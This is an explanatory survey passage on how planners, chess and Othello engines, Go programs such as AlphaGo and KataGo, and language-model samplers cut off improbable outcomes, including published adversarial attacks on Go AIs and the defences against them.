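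Sampling also acts as a cutoff, because a result with a 1% probability is missing from all 20 futures 82% of the time. In Zeno Travel, the original hindsight planner never reached the goal, which Yoon, Ruml and colleagues attribute to its samples missing the rare successes. The improved version can find these successes because it adds one plan from the all-results determinization, the optimistic method used by FF-Replan, to its samples. It reached the goal in all 30 runs.

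On the 2004 problems, the improved hindsight planner reached the goal in 468 of 600 runs, compared with 414 for the version of FF-Replan that had won. In the six problems outside Blocksworld and Boxworld, it succeeded in 137 runs, compared with 54. But the all-results version of FF-Replan had reached the goal in 532 runs in the earlier tests. On the 2006 problems, the improved hindsight planner succeeded in 60% of runs, compared with 77% for all-results FF-Replan, and did better only in exploding Blocksworld. The comparison is rough because the tests used different computers, but the results don't show that hindsight planning had overtaken the cruder all-results FF-Replan on the competition problems.

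One result looks wrong, because both hindsight planners succeeded in 28 of 30 runs each on the 2004 exploding Blocksworld problem, where the organizers put the best possible chance of success at 49%. If that figure is right, a planner would have about a one in four million chance of doing so well. Either the tests used a different version of the problem, or the organizers miscalculated.

### Planning until surprises are rare

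RFF, which won in 2008, prepares for some unlikely results before it starts acting. Teichteil-Königsbuch, Infantes and Kuter explain in *RFF* that it first uses FF to find a path based on the likeliest result of each action. It then looks for states that the actions could actually lead to but the plan doesn't cover, and uses FF to find a path from each. After each round, it simulates many runs and measures the share that reach a state without a planned action. It stops when this share is no higher than a chosen threshold.

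Suppose a delivery always takes ten drives, each with a 20% chance of ending in the wrong city. FF's original path has an 89% chance of needing a new plan along the way. The chance falls to 62% if RFF's plan covers one drive to the wrong city, 32% if it covers up to two, 12% for three and 3% for four. A threshold of 5% therefore requires a plan that covers up to four. With a threshold close to 100%, RFF would behave much like FF-Replan.

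The threshold limits the chance of having to replan, not the chance of failure, although it resembles a risk budget. If the truck is in the wrong city, replanning takes only a little computing time, but it can't help if an explosion has destroyed the table. Teichteil-Königsbuch and colleagues acknowledge that this version of RFF doesn't handle dead ends.

The 2008 results mostly fit this. Yoon, Ruml and colleagues compared RFF's competition results with their own tests of the improved hindsight planner. RFF had more successful runs in Blocksworld (364 to 270) and Boxworld (238 to 222), but fewer in Tireworld (382 to 420) and far fewer in exploding Blocksworld (58 to 214).

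FF-LAO\*, a later planner, limits the number of unlikely outcomes instead of their probability. It plans properly for a fixed number of them and uses FF for whatever comes after. Allowing for one is enough to solve the triangle tire problem, because a single flat strands the car on the short road but not on the long one.

### The winners from 2011 to 2018

Geißer, Speck and Keller write in *An Analysis of the Probabilistic Track of the IPC 2018* that later organizers responded to the success of determinization by choosing more probabilistically interesting problems. The planner PROST, which won in 2011 and 2014, searches a tree of possible actions and results by sampling. It uses a determinized problem only for its first estimate of how good each action is, then corrects that estimate with samples as the search continues.

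PROST-DD, a descendant of PROST, won in 2018. It makes its first estimates using a model that leaves out the less probable outcomes. The team entered one version that dropped outcomes with a probability below 10% and another that dropped those below 50%. These versions scored 68.8 and 66.5 out of a possible 160 points. After the competition, Geißer and colleagues reran the planners with their bugs fixed, and the two versions scored 81.6 and 80.9. The choice of cutoff made little difference overall, probably because the search that follows doesn't depend on it.

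The cutoff produced one absurd result, in the dice game Push Your Luck, where the simplified model gave zero probability to every face of any die with more than six faces. Pruss's game with many improbable prizes raises the same problem for probability discounting. PROST-DD still scored about 15 points out of 20 in Push Your Luck because its search used the real dice.

There are reasons for some caution about these scores. PROST's 2014 version ran in 2018 only as a baseline, but it scored 74.7, more than the official winner. With the bugs fixed, the runner-up, SOGBOFA, came first with 91.0. The scoring system is also unstable, because it measures each planner against the best competitor on each problem. Geißer and colleagues give an example in which planner A beats planner B 1.5 to 1.2. If both are measured against the best possible result instead, B wins 1.01 to 0.55.

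### The price of a mistake

Ignoring improbable results does little harm when the planner can undo its mistakes. If an action has an ignored result with probability p, and recovering from that result takes r extra actions, then ignoring it adds at most p × r actions on average. For example, if a truck has a 20% chance of getting lost on each drive and needs two extra drives to get back on course, ignoring that chance adds at most 0.4 drives on average each time. In Blocksworld the average added is often close to zero, because the best response to a slipped block is usually to pick it up again, which a replanner does anyway.

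If the planner hits a dead end, r is the value of everything it could still have achieved. Replanning can't reduce that loss, because it starts only after the harm has happened. Stochastic MPC differs mainly in that it limits the risk before each move. Schmalz notes in *Probabilistic Replanning with Guarantees* that current probabilistic replanners can't guarantee that their plans will reach the goal, and proposes one designed to provide guarantees.

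The competition results don't show how many real tasks are like Blocksworld and how many are like the roof, because the organizers chose the proportions. Younes and colleagues concluded afterwards that adding random failures to a classic problem wasn't enough to make it interesting. Unlike a robot, each planner also received the correct probability of every result and the exact state after each action, so no event occurred that was missing from its model.

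In problems without action costs, every failed run scored zero, so a stranded car counted the same as a broken neck would have. Thirty runs are also too few to reveal rare disasters.

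## Measured errors from pruning in chess and Othello programs

In chess, an opponent chooses the outcome of each move, whereas the server in the planning competitions drew outcomes at random. Chess programs skip some lines of play because there are far too many to examine.

Minimax search looks ahead a fixed number of plies, where a ply is one move by one player. The program scores each final position with an evaluation function, which estimates how far ahead a player is, usually in pawns. It then works backwards, assuming both players always choose their best move.

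Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer as a full search with less work. Suppose the program has found that move A leaves White at least one pawn ahead. It then considers move B, and the first reply it tries wins White's knight for nothing. Move B is certainly worse than A, so the program can skip Black's other replies, which can't make B any better for White.

The program keeps two bounds for each position. The lower bound, α, is the score that the player to move can already get elsewhere. The upper bound, β, is the score at which the opponent would avoid the position because the opponent can do better elsewhere. Once the score reaches β, the program can stop searching the position.

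As Björnsson and Marsland explain in *Multi-Cut αβ-Pruning in Game-Tree Search*, the work alpha-beta saves over minimax depends on trying good moves first. With 35 legal moves in every position, an eight-ply minimax search has to score about 2.3 trillion final positions. Alpha-beta with perfect move ordering scores about 3 million, but every two further plies still multiply the work by 35.

Forward pruning saves more computation by skipping lines that look irrelevant but haven't been proven so, which means it can change the result of the search. Until the mid-1970s, most chess programs considered only a few plausible moves in each position. *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (David-Tabibi and Netanyahu, 2008) recounts that these programs missed too many tactics and lost to programs that searched every move. Forward pruning returned in a safer form in the early 1990s, and programs using it won every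 World Computer Chess Championship from 1992 until at least the time of the paper's experiments.

### Predicting a deep search from a shallow one

ProbCut, which Buro (1995) developed for the board game Othello, uses a quick search to guess what a slow one would find. Buro (2000), in *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning*, models the relationship as

v_d = a × v_s + b + e

Here v_s is the score from the shallow search and v_d is the score from the deep search. The program's author runs both searches on many sample positions and fits a and b by linear regression. The error e is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

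With eight plies left, the program first searches four. It skips the deep search if the predicted score exceeds β by a large enough margin:

a × v_s + b ≥ β + tσ

Under the model, the probability that the deep search would also reach β is Φ((a × v_s + b − β)/σ), so the rule is the same as

P(v_d ≥ β) ≥ Φ(t) = 1 − δ

This test is a chance constraint on the decision to stop searching, and tσ is a margin like the distance the robot kept from the wall. A similar test skips positions that almost certainly score below α.

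Buro's program, Logistello, worked best with t = 1.5, which allows up to a 6.7% chance that a cut is wrong. It won 74% of the points in 70 games against a version that searched every move. *Multi-ProbCut Search* (Buro, 2002) reports that t of about 1.0, which allows a 16% chance of error, did almost as well. These limits would be too risky for a robot, but a wrong cut in Othello can lose at most one game, so Buro could set the limit by counting wins.

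The limit also applies to each cut separately, and no joint risk budget covers them all. A search makes so many cuts that some are almost certainly wrong.

Multi-ProbCut uses several pairs of search depths, with a five-ply search predicting the result of one as deep as 17 plies, and different thresholds for different stages of the game. It won 72% of the points against ordinary ProbCut in 140 games and about 80% against the full search. It matched the full search's strength with only 4% of the thinking time.

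ProbCut was harder to apply to chess than to Othello. In *First Experimental Results of ProbCut Applied to Chess*, Jiang and Buro fitted the model to about 2,700 positions using the program Crafty. For a four-ply search predicting an eight-ply one in the middle game, σ was 0.82 pawns. With t = 1.5, the margin was therefore 1.23 pawns, and Crafty cut too rarely to gain any speed. With t = 1.0, it searched 11.6 plies on average instead of 11.5 and played no better.

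The errors weren't Gaussian. In roughly one position in 1,000, the shallow search missed a checkmate that the deep search found. Under the fitted model, even a ten-pawn error would be practically impossible, at 12 standard deviations. Jiang and Buro left the missed checkmates out of the regression because a program's score for checkmate is an arbitrary large number. As a result, the threshold doesn't account for the worst errors.

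Multi-ProbCut did better, scoring 59.4% against the original Crafty in a 64-game match. This was the best of 16 such matches with different thresholds, so luck probably contributed, but the 55% average over all 16 still suggests a real gain. However, according to Chessprogramming Wiki's *ProbCut*, Crafty's author, Robert Hyatt, eventually found the method somewhat worse in every test he tried. Stockfish, now one of the strongest chess programs, adopted ProbCut successfully some years later.

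### Letting the opponent move twice

Chess programs already had a competing method. Null-move pruning relies on the fact that having the move is nearly always an advantage in chess. If a player could skip a turn and still be winning, the player's best real move should be at least as good. The program does the following:

1. It checks that the player to move isn't in check and that the previous move wasn't also a pass.
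2. It passes, and searches the opponent's moves to a depth reduced by R extra plies, usually two or three.
3. If the player who passed still scores β or more, it skips the position.
4. Otherwise, it searches the real moves as usual.

With eight plies left and R = 3, the program searches four plies after the pass instead of seven. It relies on the opponent's free move as its safety margin, instead of ProbCut's tσ, and uses no explicit probability.

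The method fails in zugzwang, where a player would be better off not moving. Suppose White has a king on f6 and a pawn on e7, Black has only a king on e8, and it is Black's turn. Black's only legal move is to d7. White's king then goes to f7, and the pawn becomes a queen. If Black could pass, White would have to choose between giving up the pawn and moving the king to e6, which leaves Black with no legal move and draws the game. The null-move search therefore scores a lost position as a draw, and a program playing White may reject the winning pawn move from e6 to e7.

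For this reason, programs commonly turn off null-move pruning in late endgames. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu instead verify the cut. When the null-move search reaches β, their program still searches the real moves, but one ply less deeply than usual. Within that search, it accepts null-move cuts without verifying them. If no real move reaches β, the program has found a zugzwang, so it restores the full depth and searches again. In the pawn ending, it would try the king move to d7 and find that Black loses.

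They compared the methods on several sets of problems:

| Test | R = 1 | R = 2 | R = 3 | R = 3, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 138 tactical problems, 10 plies: positions searched | 11.0 billion | 1.9 billion | 0.9 billion | 1.4 billion |
| The same problems: solved | 71 | 66 | 65 | 71 |
| 434 checkmates in four moves, 8 plies: solved | 433 | 385 | 379 | 431 |
| 353 checkmates in five moves, 10 plies: solved | 347 | 292 | 286 | 340 |

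Raising R from 1 to 3 without verification cut the work on the tactical problems by 92%, but the program then missed 55 of the 434 shorter checkmates, up from one. Adding verification at R = 3 recovered nearly all of them and took about two thirds more work. In 100 games against standard pruning with R = 2, the verified version scored 68.5 points.

The problem sets left out positions in which either side had only a king and pawns, where zugzwang is most common. The table therefore mainly shows errors caused by searching less deeply, and gives little evidence of how often zugzwang loses a game.

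### Searching unlikely moves less deeply

With late move reductions, a program searches less promising moves to a shallower depth instead of skipping them. It ranks the moves using results from earlier searches and which moves have worked well elsewhere in the tree. It searches the first few to full depth and the later ones a few plies less deeply. If a later move beats the best score so far, the program searches it again to full depth.

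The second search runs only when a move looks good in the shallow search, so it catches overrated moves but misses good moves that look bad there.

Sacrifices often look bad at first. Suppose White has a king on g1, a queen on c4 and a knight on h6. Black has a king on h8, a queen on b2, a rook on f8 and pawns on g7 and h7. White can move the queen to g8, giving check. The knight protects the queen, so Black has to take it with the rook, and the knight then gives checkmate from f7. If the program cuts the search to two plies, it stops after Black takes the queen. Programs normally go on to examine further captures, but the knight's move to f7 isn't a capture, so White seems to have lost the queen for nothing.

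Most programs avoid this mistake by not reducing the search depth for checks and captures. These moves can change the score abruptly, so a shallow search predicts their value poorly. Searching to full depth after a check also takes relatively little computation, because the opponent has few legal replies. This exemption does not cover quiet sacrifices, which neither give check nor capture anything.

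In Björnsson and Marsland's multi-cut pruning, the program searches up to ten moves two plies less deeply at positions predicted to reach β. If three of the moves reach β, it prunes the position, on the assumption that at least one of the three would also reach β in a full search.

They tested the reasoning on 100,000 positions that their program, The Turk, expected to reach β. This expectation was wrong for 2.5% of them. Positions that did reach β had an average of 20.6 moves that looked good enough in a shallow search, compared with 0.17 in the positions that didn't. Several promising moves are therefore strong evidence that a cut is safe.

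### Solved problems and won games

A program can solve almost as many problems after a change and still play worse. In *Risk Management in Game-Tree Pruning*, Björnsson and Marsland also tried a looser form of null-move pruning, which made a cut even if the score fell slightly short of β. They compared each version with the original program, which already used ordinary null-move pruning:

| Change | Positions searched | Problems solved | Match against the original |
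|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-cut | 82% | 99.1% | 174.5–145.5 |
| Cuts up to 0.1 pawns short of β | 84% | 98.9% | 53.5–46.5 |
| Cuts up to 0.2 pawns short of β | 75% | 98.8% | 41–59 |
| Shortfall varies with the number of alternatives | 89% | 99.4% | 55.5–44.5 |

The first two columns of figures are relative to the original program. The versions with fixed shortfalls of 0.1 and 0.2 pawns solved almost the same number of problems, but the 0.2-pawn version clearly lost its match. The problems tested tactics, and Björnsson and Marsland think the looser cuts also harmed quieter play. A 100-game match has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the two narrow wins are weak evidence. The multi-cut result is more reliable because it comes from 320 games.

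Matches between two versions of the same program can also exaggerate a gain. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Null Move Pruning Test Results* describes a 2007 test in which Mark Lefler raised R from 3 to 4 when more than seven plies remained. The new version gained about 50 Elo points against the old one, equivalent to an expected score of 57%. It gained only about 20 points against other programs, which was within the margin of error.

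Chess programmers have largely drawn the same lesson. In *Null move pruning = lottery?*, OliverBr (2020) quotes a programmer who recommends using test positions only as a basic check and playing many games to measure progress. The programmer calls null-move pruning risky but thinks a program without it would struggle to pass a rating of 2,000. Stockfish's developers keep or drop a proposed pruning rule based on its results in thousands of games. This method measures a rule's average effect well, but a rule can pass even if it always fails in some rare type of position.

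### How errors reach the chosen move

Many wrong cuts do no harm. If the program overestimates one move but another is just as good, the position keeps its score. The last version in the table therefore allows a larger shortfall where the player has passed more promising alternatives on the way to the position.

Lim and Lee (2006), in *Properties of Forward Pruning in Game-Tree Search*, prove that if one random position at a given level gets the wrong score, the chance that this changes the score two plies higher is at most 1/b, where b is the number of moves per position. With 35 moves, that is less than 3%. But searching two plies deeper also multiplies the number of positions at the deepest level by 35² = 1,225. If the program makes errors at a constant rate, their number grows faster than minimax filters them out.

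This suggests pruning less near the end of the search, where there are the most positions. Heinz (1999) had already found something similar with the chess program DarkThought. His adaptive null-move pruning uses R = 3 in the upper part of the tree and R = 2 near the end. At depths of 8 to 12 plies, it reduced the search by 10–30% compared with standard null-move pruning, without weakening the program's tactics. According to Lim and Lee, Heinz had expected the opposite arrangement to work best. Milos argued in *Using Heinz in 2010 is not optimal* that these values of R were too small once programs typically searched 15 to 20 plies.

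The gain from pruning also depends on the game. In *An Analysis of Forward Pruning*, Smith and Nau (1994) simulated two kinds of random game with three moves per position. In one, alternative moves tended to have similar values, and in the other, the values at the end of the game were independent. Their pruning discarded the move that looked worst in each position. By their formulas, a full search to eight plies generates 9,840 positions, while a pruned search to 11 plies generates 6,141.

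When both searches examined the same number of positions, the pruned search generally made better decisions if alternative moves had similar values and slightly worse ones if they didn't. Discarding a move does little harm when it is worth about as much as the others, and the extra depth more than compensates. Neither search used alpha-beta, so the size of the gain doesn't apply directly to real programs. Smith and Nau add that a program must also recognize the exceptional positions where one move is much better than the rest. Exempting checks and captures from pruning is a crude way to do this.

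Errors in pruning the opponent's moves are more dangerous than errors in pruning the program's own. If the program prunes only its own moves, it may overlook a good plan, but it never overrates a move. If it prunes the opponent's replies, it may miss the one that refutes a terrible move and then choose that move. Lim and Lee simulated a million random games for each setting, with five moves per position and three of them pruned. The program chose one of the two worst moves far more often when it pruned the opponent's replies. In a small preliminary chess test, pruning the program's own moves more aggressively also gave better results.

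These errors are also systematic. A program that misjudges a zugzwang will usually misjudge it again whenever it searches the same position in the same way. Pruning can still improve the program's average results, because most games never reach such a position and the extra depth helps in nearly all of them. This average applies to play against opponents who don't look for positions the program misjudges. The same is true of programs that use Monte Carlo tree search, which uses sampling to concentrate on promising moves.

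## Opponents who play the moves a program thinks unlikely

A Go position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and programs based on alpha-beta search never played Go well. The strongest Go programs use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds its tree one simulation at a time and devotes most simulations to moves that look promising. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, which combined this search with neural networks and was the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap.

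### How the search divides its effort

AlphaGo's policy network estimates how likely a strong human is to play each legal move. Silver and colleagues trained it on about 30 million positions from online games, and it predicted the human's move 57% of the time. A second network, the value network, estimates who will win, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Each simulation has three steps:

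1. Starting from the current position, follow the tree downwards, always taking the move with the highest score for the player whose turn it is.
2. At the edge of the tree, estimate the position's value by averaging the value network's output with the result of a fast, partly random continuation to the end of the game.
3. Use this estimate to update the average value of every move along the path.

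The score of a move a is

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the move's average value so far, P(a) is the probability the policy network gives it, n(a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N is the number that have tried any move from that position. The constant c was 5 in the version that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in 2015. If several moves have the same average value, the search tries them roughly in proportion to their probabilities. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

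Suppose a move's value stays 0.1 below the leading move's score, which is about five percentage points of winning chance. The search will have tried it about 5 × P × √N / 0.1 times:

| Simulations from the position | Move rated 10% | Move rated 1% | Move rated 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 200 | 20 | 0 |
| 40,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 million | 5,000 | 500 | 5 |
| 100 million | 50,000 | 5,000 | 50 |

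A move rated one in 10,000 therefore gets only five of the first million simulations. Five is too few to learn much, because AlphaGo normally added the position after a move to its tree only once it had tried the move more than 40 times. Moves further ahead get even fewer simulations. If 4% of a million simulations reach a later position, the search tries a one-in-10,000 reply there once.

This cutoff is soft because √N keeps growing, so the search eventually tries every move, whereas forward pruning in a chess program can drop a line outright. But finding the best move may take a very long time. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, cite a proof that for UCT, an older version of the search, the time needed can grow faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree.

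The cutoff excludes more moves when the policy network concentrates its probability on fewer of them. Silver and colleagues trained a second policy network to win games instead of imitating humans. It beat the first network in over 80% of games when neither used search, but AlphaGo's search worked better with the first. They suggest this is because humans choose from a wider range of promising moves.

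### Shallow traps in chess

Even without learned probabilities, Monte Carlo tree search can miss a strong reply. In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) tested UCT, a version of this search whose exploration bonus depends only on how often it has tried each move.

A player is "at risk" if some legal move would let the opponent force a win. The position after that move is a trap, and its level is the number of plies the opponent needs to win. For example, if a Black move lets White force checkmate in three plies by sacrificing the queen and then mating with the knight, that move leads into a level-3 trap.

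Researchers examined positions from 200 grandmaster games at four points between ply 15 and ply 63, looking for traps of up to level 5. At ply 47, about 12% of the positions had one. In 200 games where a third of the moves were random, the figure at that ply was as high as 15%. These counts include blunders that no grandmaster would consider. Similar traps are unlikely in Go, where the winner is the player with more territory and a game rarely ends abruptly.

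They then gave UCT as much search effort as minimax needed to detect the trap. The correct value of a move into a trap is −1. The table shows UCT's estimates for one position at each level:

| Level of trap | Move that UCT preferred | Move into the trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

UCT ranked the losing move lower every time, but at levels 5 and 7 the difference was tiny, partly because UCT averages its simulations. Suppose the opponent has 30 replies, one that wins immediately and 29 that lead to even positions. After one simulation of each, the average is −0.03. It approaches −1 only once the search concentrates on the winning reply, which is hard when a winning reply looks ordinary until several moves later.

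Ramanujan and colleagues also started UCT inside the trap, so it couldn't neglect the losing move. It soon recognized a level-3 trap. At level 5, its estimate stayed above −0.15 even with ten times the effort that minimax needed, and it spent nearly 70% of its time looking deeper than the five plies that mattered. At level 7, it found the win in some runs and missed it in others.

Such mistakes are often serious in chess. Nguyen and Ramanujan used deep Stockfish searches to judge who was ahead in a large sample of positions. In 40–50% of them, more than 90% of the alternatives to the best move would have given the opponent the advantage. This overstates the danger somewhat, because they counted even a tiny advantage as a win. They also built artificial games in which more search made UCT's decisions worse.

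### Moves 78 and 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Lee won game 4 after playing a surprising move in the centre, move 78. Google DeepMind's project page, *AlphaGo*, puts the chance of anyone playing it at one in 10,000. It gives the same odds for AlphaGo's own move 37 in game 2, which helped the program win. Both figures probably come from the policy network.

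DeepMind's team said fairly little about what went wrong in game 4. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote during the game that AlphaGo's mistake was move 79 and that it "only came to that realisation on around move 87". After the game, Hassabis said that Lee's play had pressured AlphaGo into mistakes, beSUCCESS reported. David Silver, the lead researcher, said that a strong player might be able to push the program into "holes in its knowledge", and that internal tests alone rarely find them.

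The explanation that AlphaGo had hardly examined move 78 came from Go players. In the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, Solomon argued that a different reply at move 79 would have been stronger, and another contributor pointed out that AlphaGo may have had little stored analysis of such an unlikely move. This fits AlphaGo's published design, which keeps the part of the search tree below each move played and discards the rest. When an opponent plays an expected move, AlphaGo may already have run thousands of simulations from the resulting position, compared with only a handful for an unexpected move.

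However, once Lee had played move 78, its low probability no longer mattered. AlphaGo searched the actual position for its usual minute or so and still chose a bad reply. Its estimate of its winning chances then stayed too high for about eight more moves. A contributor to the thread concluded that more time on move 79 probably wouldn't have helped, because the danger lay too deep in the tree. AlphaGo may have neglected other unlikely moves further down, or its networks may have misjudged the positions there, but DeepMind's statements don't establish which.

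Move 37 shows how AlphaGo's search can lead to a different choice from the one its policy network favors. Once the search has tried an unlikely move, a high average value can outweigh the move's low probability and lead to more simulations of it. If the search first tries the move after running 40,000 simulations of another, the new move needs more than 40,000 to become the most visited. AlphaGo also searched longer when the most visited move didn't have the highest average value, which gave moves found late more time to accumulate visits.

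Two moves with the same odds had opposite results. Move 37 was easier for AlphaGo to find, because all its simulations started from the position where it could play the move. Before Lee played move 78, AlphaGo could try it only in the simulations that reached the position where Lee could play it.

### A program trained to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to find such weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which uses a similar search. This adversary played training games against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network about any position. When its search reached KataGo's turn, the adversary drew a move from KataGo's policy network, so it planned against the moves KataGo was likely to make instead of the best possible replies.

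The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. A simple rule against early passing stopped this completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary, which lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and captures the whole ring. These are its results against KataGo without the passing rule, with visits as a measure of how much KataGo searched:

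| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary used only 600 visits, and its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. The adversary generally plays so badly that human amateurs can beat it.

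People can learn the method too. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of their online games without computer help. The expert even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start.

### Training KataGo to defend itself

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began using positions with such rings to start a small share of its training games. The later networks defended well against the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested whether this and two other defences would hold against newly trained adversaries.

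For the second defence, they trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. New adversaries beat all three defences, again by capturing rings:

| Defence | KataGo-style program's visits | New adversary's wins |
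|---|---|---|
| Prepared positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Prepared positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The programs differ in strength, and the adversaries had different amounts of training, so the rows are not a ranking of the defences. The transformer program, for instance, needed 32,768 visits to reach the level of top humans.

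The defences made attacks harder. One adversary that had never trained against the earlier rounds beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 visits, but in only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one known adversary took little compute. But the networks did not learn a general defence, and a slightly different ring often beat them again. Beginners can easily learn to defend against all these variants.

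### Neglected moves and misjudged positions

Wang and colleagues found that KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. It was therefore misjudging positions already on the board. If it had lost only because its search neglected the adversary's moves, its estimates should have dropped as soon as those moves were played.

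In comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu gave further evidence for this. In many test positions, the error disappeared when Wu broke the ring at one point but left the surrounded stones surrounded. A group of stones is captured when it has no liberties, which are the empty points next to it. Wu's explanation is that a convolutional network may count liberties by passing subtotals from stone to stone. In a ring, the subtotals can keep circulating, so the network counts the same liberties repeatedly and evaluates the group as safe.

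Wu was more than 70% confident that something like this was happening. The later vision transformer result weakens the part of the explanation that depends on convolution. Wu's other point, that training includes too few large rings for the networks to learn about them, still fits the evidence.

Search can correct a misjudged position only by getting close enough to the capture for the network to recognize it. Extra visits both reach neglected moves and look further ahead, so the fall in the adversary's win rate from 97.3% to 72% can't be used to measure how much neglect contributed. Raising the policy network's probabilities for the adversary's moves while leaving the value estimates unchanged would test this directly.

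The two errors also tend to occur together. KataGo gets its probabilities and value estimates from a single network. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the same design in AlphaGo Zero. If the network misses a threat, it may rate the threatening move as unlikely and the resulting position as safe.

This seems to have happened in another attack that Tseng and colleagues found. KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it recapturing. The attack beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits but worked less well against deeper searches. In comments on *Beyond the Board*, a reader suggested that the search never reached the disaster because the network gave the moves low values. Wu replied that it was a blind spot, two or three moves deep, "of both the policy and value heads". A deeper search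 fixes it more easily than the ring attack because the damage comes sooner.

### Improbable in ordinary play, likely against an opponent

Wu estimated that vulnerable large rings occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games. Even if KataGo lost all of those games, the weakness would account for at most one loss in every 1,000 games against ordinary opponents. The weakness would therefore have fit within a 1% risk budget based on ordinary games, yet the adversary won 973 games in 1,000.

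Let L be the loss when an ignored case occurs, and let p be the probability of that case when nobody is trying to cause it. The expected loss from ignoring the case is then p × L. Against an opponent, the expected loss is q × L, where q is the probability that the opponent finds the case and can steer the game into it. A small p doesn't make q small, and can even make it larger, because a program that learns from its own games gets little practice at rare positions.

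The rover on its ledge has no opponent, so p is the right number to use. For KataGo, q depends on how hard the weakness is to find and how easily an opponent can create the position. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one graphics processor. Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before, although Go players had used KataGo widely since 2019.

An opponent also needs to do more than surprise the program. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) compares several ways of attacking models that generate sequences of moves in a board game. One attack always plays the legal move that the model rates least likely. Another plays the move after which the model is most likely to make an illegal one. Only the second directly targets mistakes. The first takes the model into unfamiliar positions, but many moves are unlikely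 simply because they are bad.

Ordinary matches are a poor way to estimate q. By Wu's estimate, three thousand normal games would contain at most about three vulnerable rings, and a strong program might win those games anyway if its opponent didn't know how to exploit the rings. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found a similar gap in the card game *Legends of Code and Magic*, where two programs closely matched in direct play differed by 28 percentage points against opponents trained to beat them, though this result comes from only one training run for each program.

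A designer can instead make the search more pessimistic. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) adapts Monte Carlo tree search to assume the worst outcome probabilities and rewards within a chosen set, and proves that this need not slow the search's convergence. As with a robot controller designed for bounded errors, the protection covers only the possibilities the designer included in the set.

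The value of q can also change suddenly. After Wang and colleagues published their results, other players used ring attacks to beat several top Go programs, including FineArt, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Opponents now knew which unlikely positions to aim for, though the programs were no weaker than before.

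## Cutting off improbable words in language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may contain 50,000 tokens, and converts the scores into probabilities. A sampler then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Truncation sampling sets the probabilities of the least likely tokens to zero before the draw. A truncating sampler therefore never produces a token below its cutoff, whereas AlphaGo's search eventually tries even a move given a probability of one in 10,000.

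Always picking the most probable token removes the randomness but works badly for open-ended writing. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large continue a news story about unicorns. Beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation as a whole, ended up repeating the name of a Mexican university, and randomly sampling from the full vocabulary produced gibberish.

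Users can also set a temperature, T. The sampler divides every score by T before computing the probabilities, which makes each token's new probability proportional to p^(1/T), where p is its original probability. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, and a temperature below 1 sharpens it.

### Top-k, top-p and min-p

The three best-known rules differ in which tokens they keep:

- Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens.
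- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Holtzman and colleagues introduced it.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least b × p_max, where p_max is the probability of the likeliest token and b is a chosen fraction. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed the rule and recommend setting b between 0.05 and 0.1.

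The sampler then divides the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.

Suppose the vocabulary has only six tokens. In one context their probabilities are peaked, and in another they are nearly flat:

| Rule | Peaked: 88%, 6%, 3%, 1.5%, 1%, 0.5% | Flat: 24%, 20%, 18%, 16%, 13%, 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 3 | Keeps 3 tokens, total 97% | Keeps 3 tokens, total 62% |
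| Top-p, p = 0.9 | Keeps 2 tokens, total 94% | Keeps 5 tokens, total 91% |
| Min-p, b = 0.1 | Keeps 1 token, total 88% | Keeps all 6 tokens |

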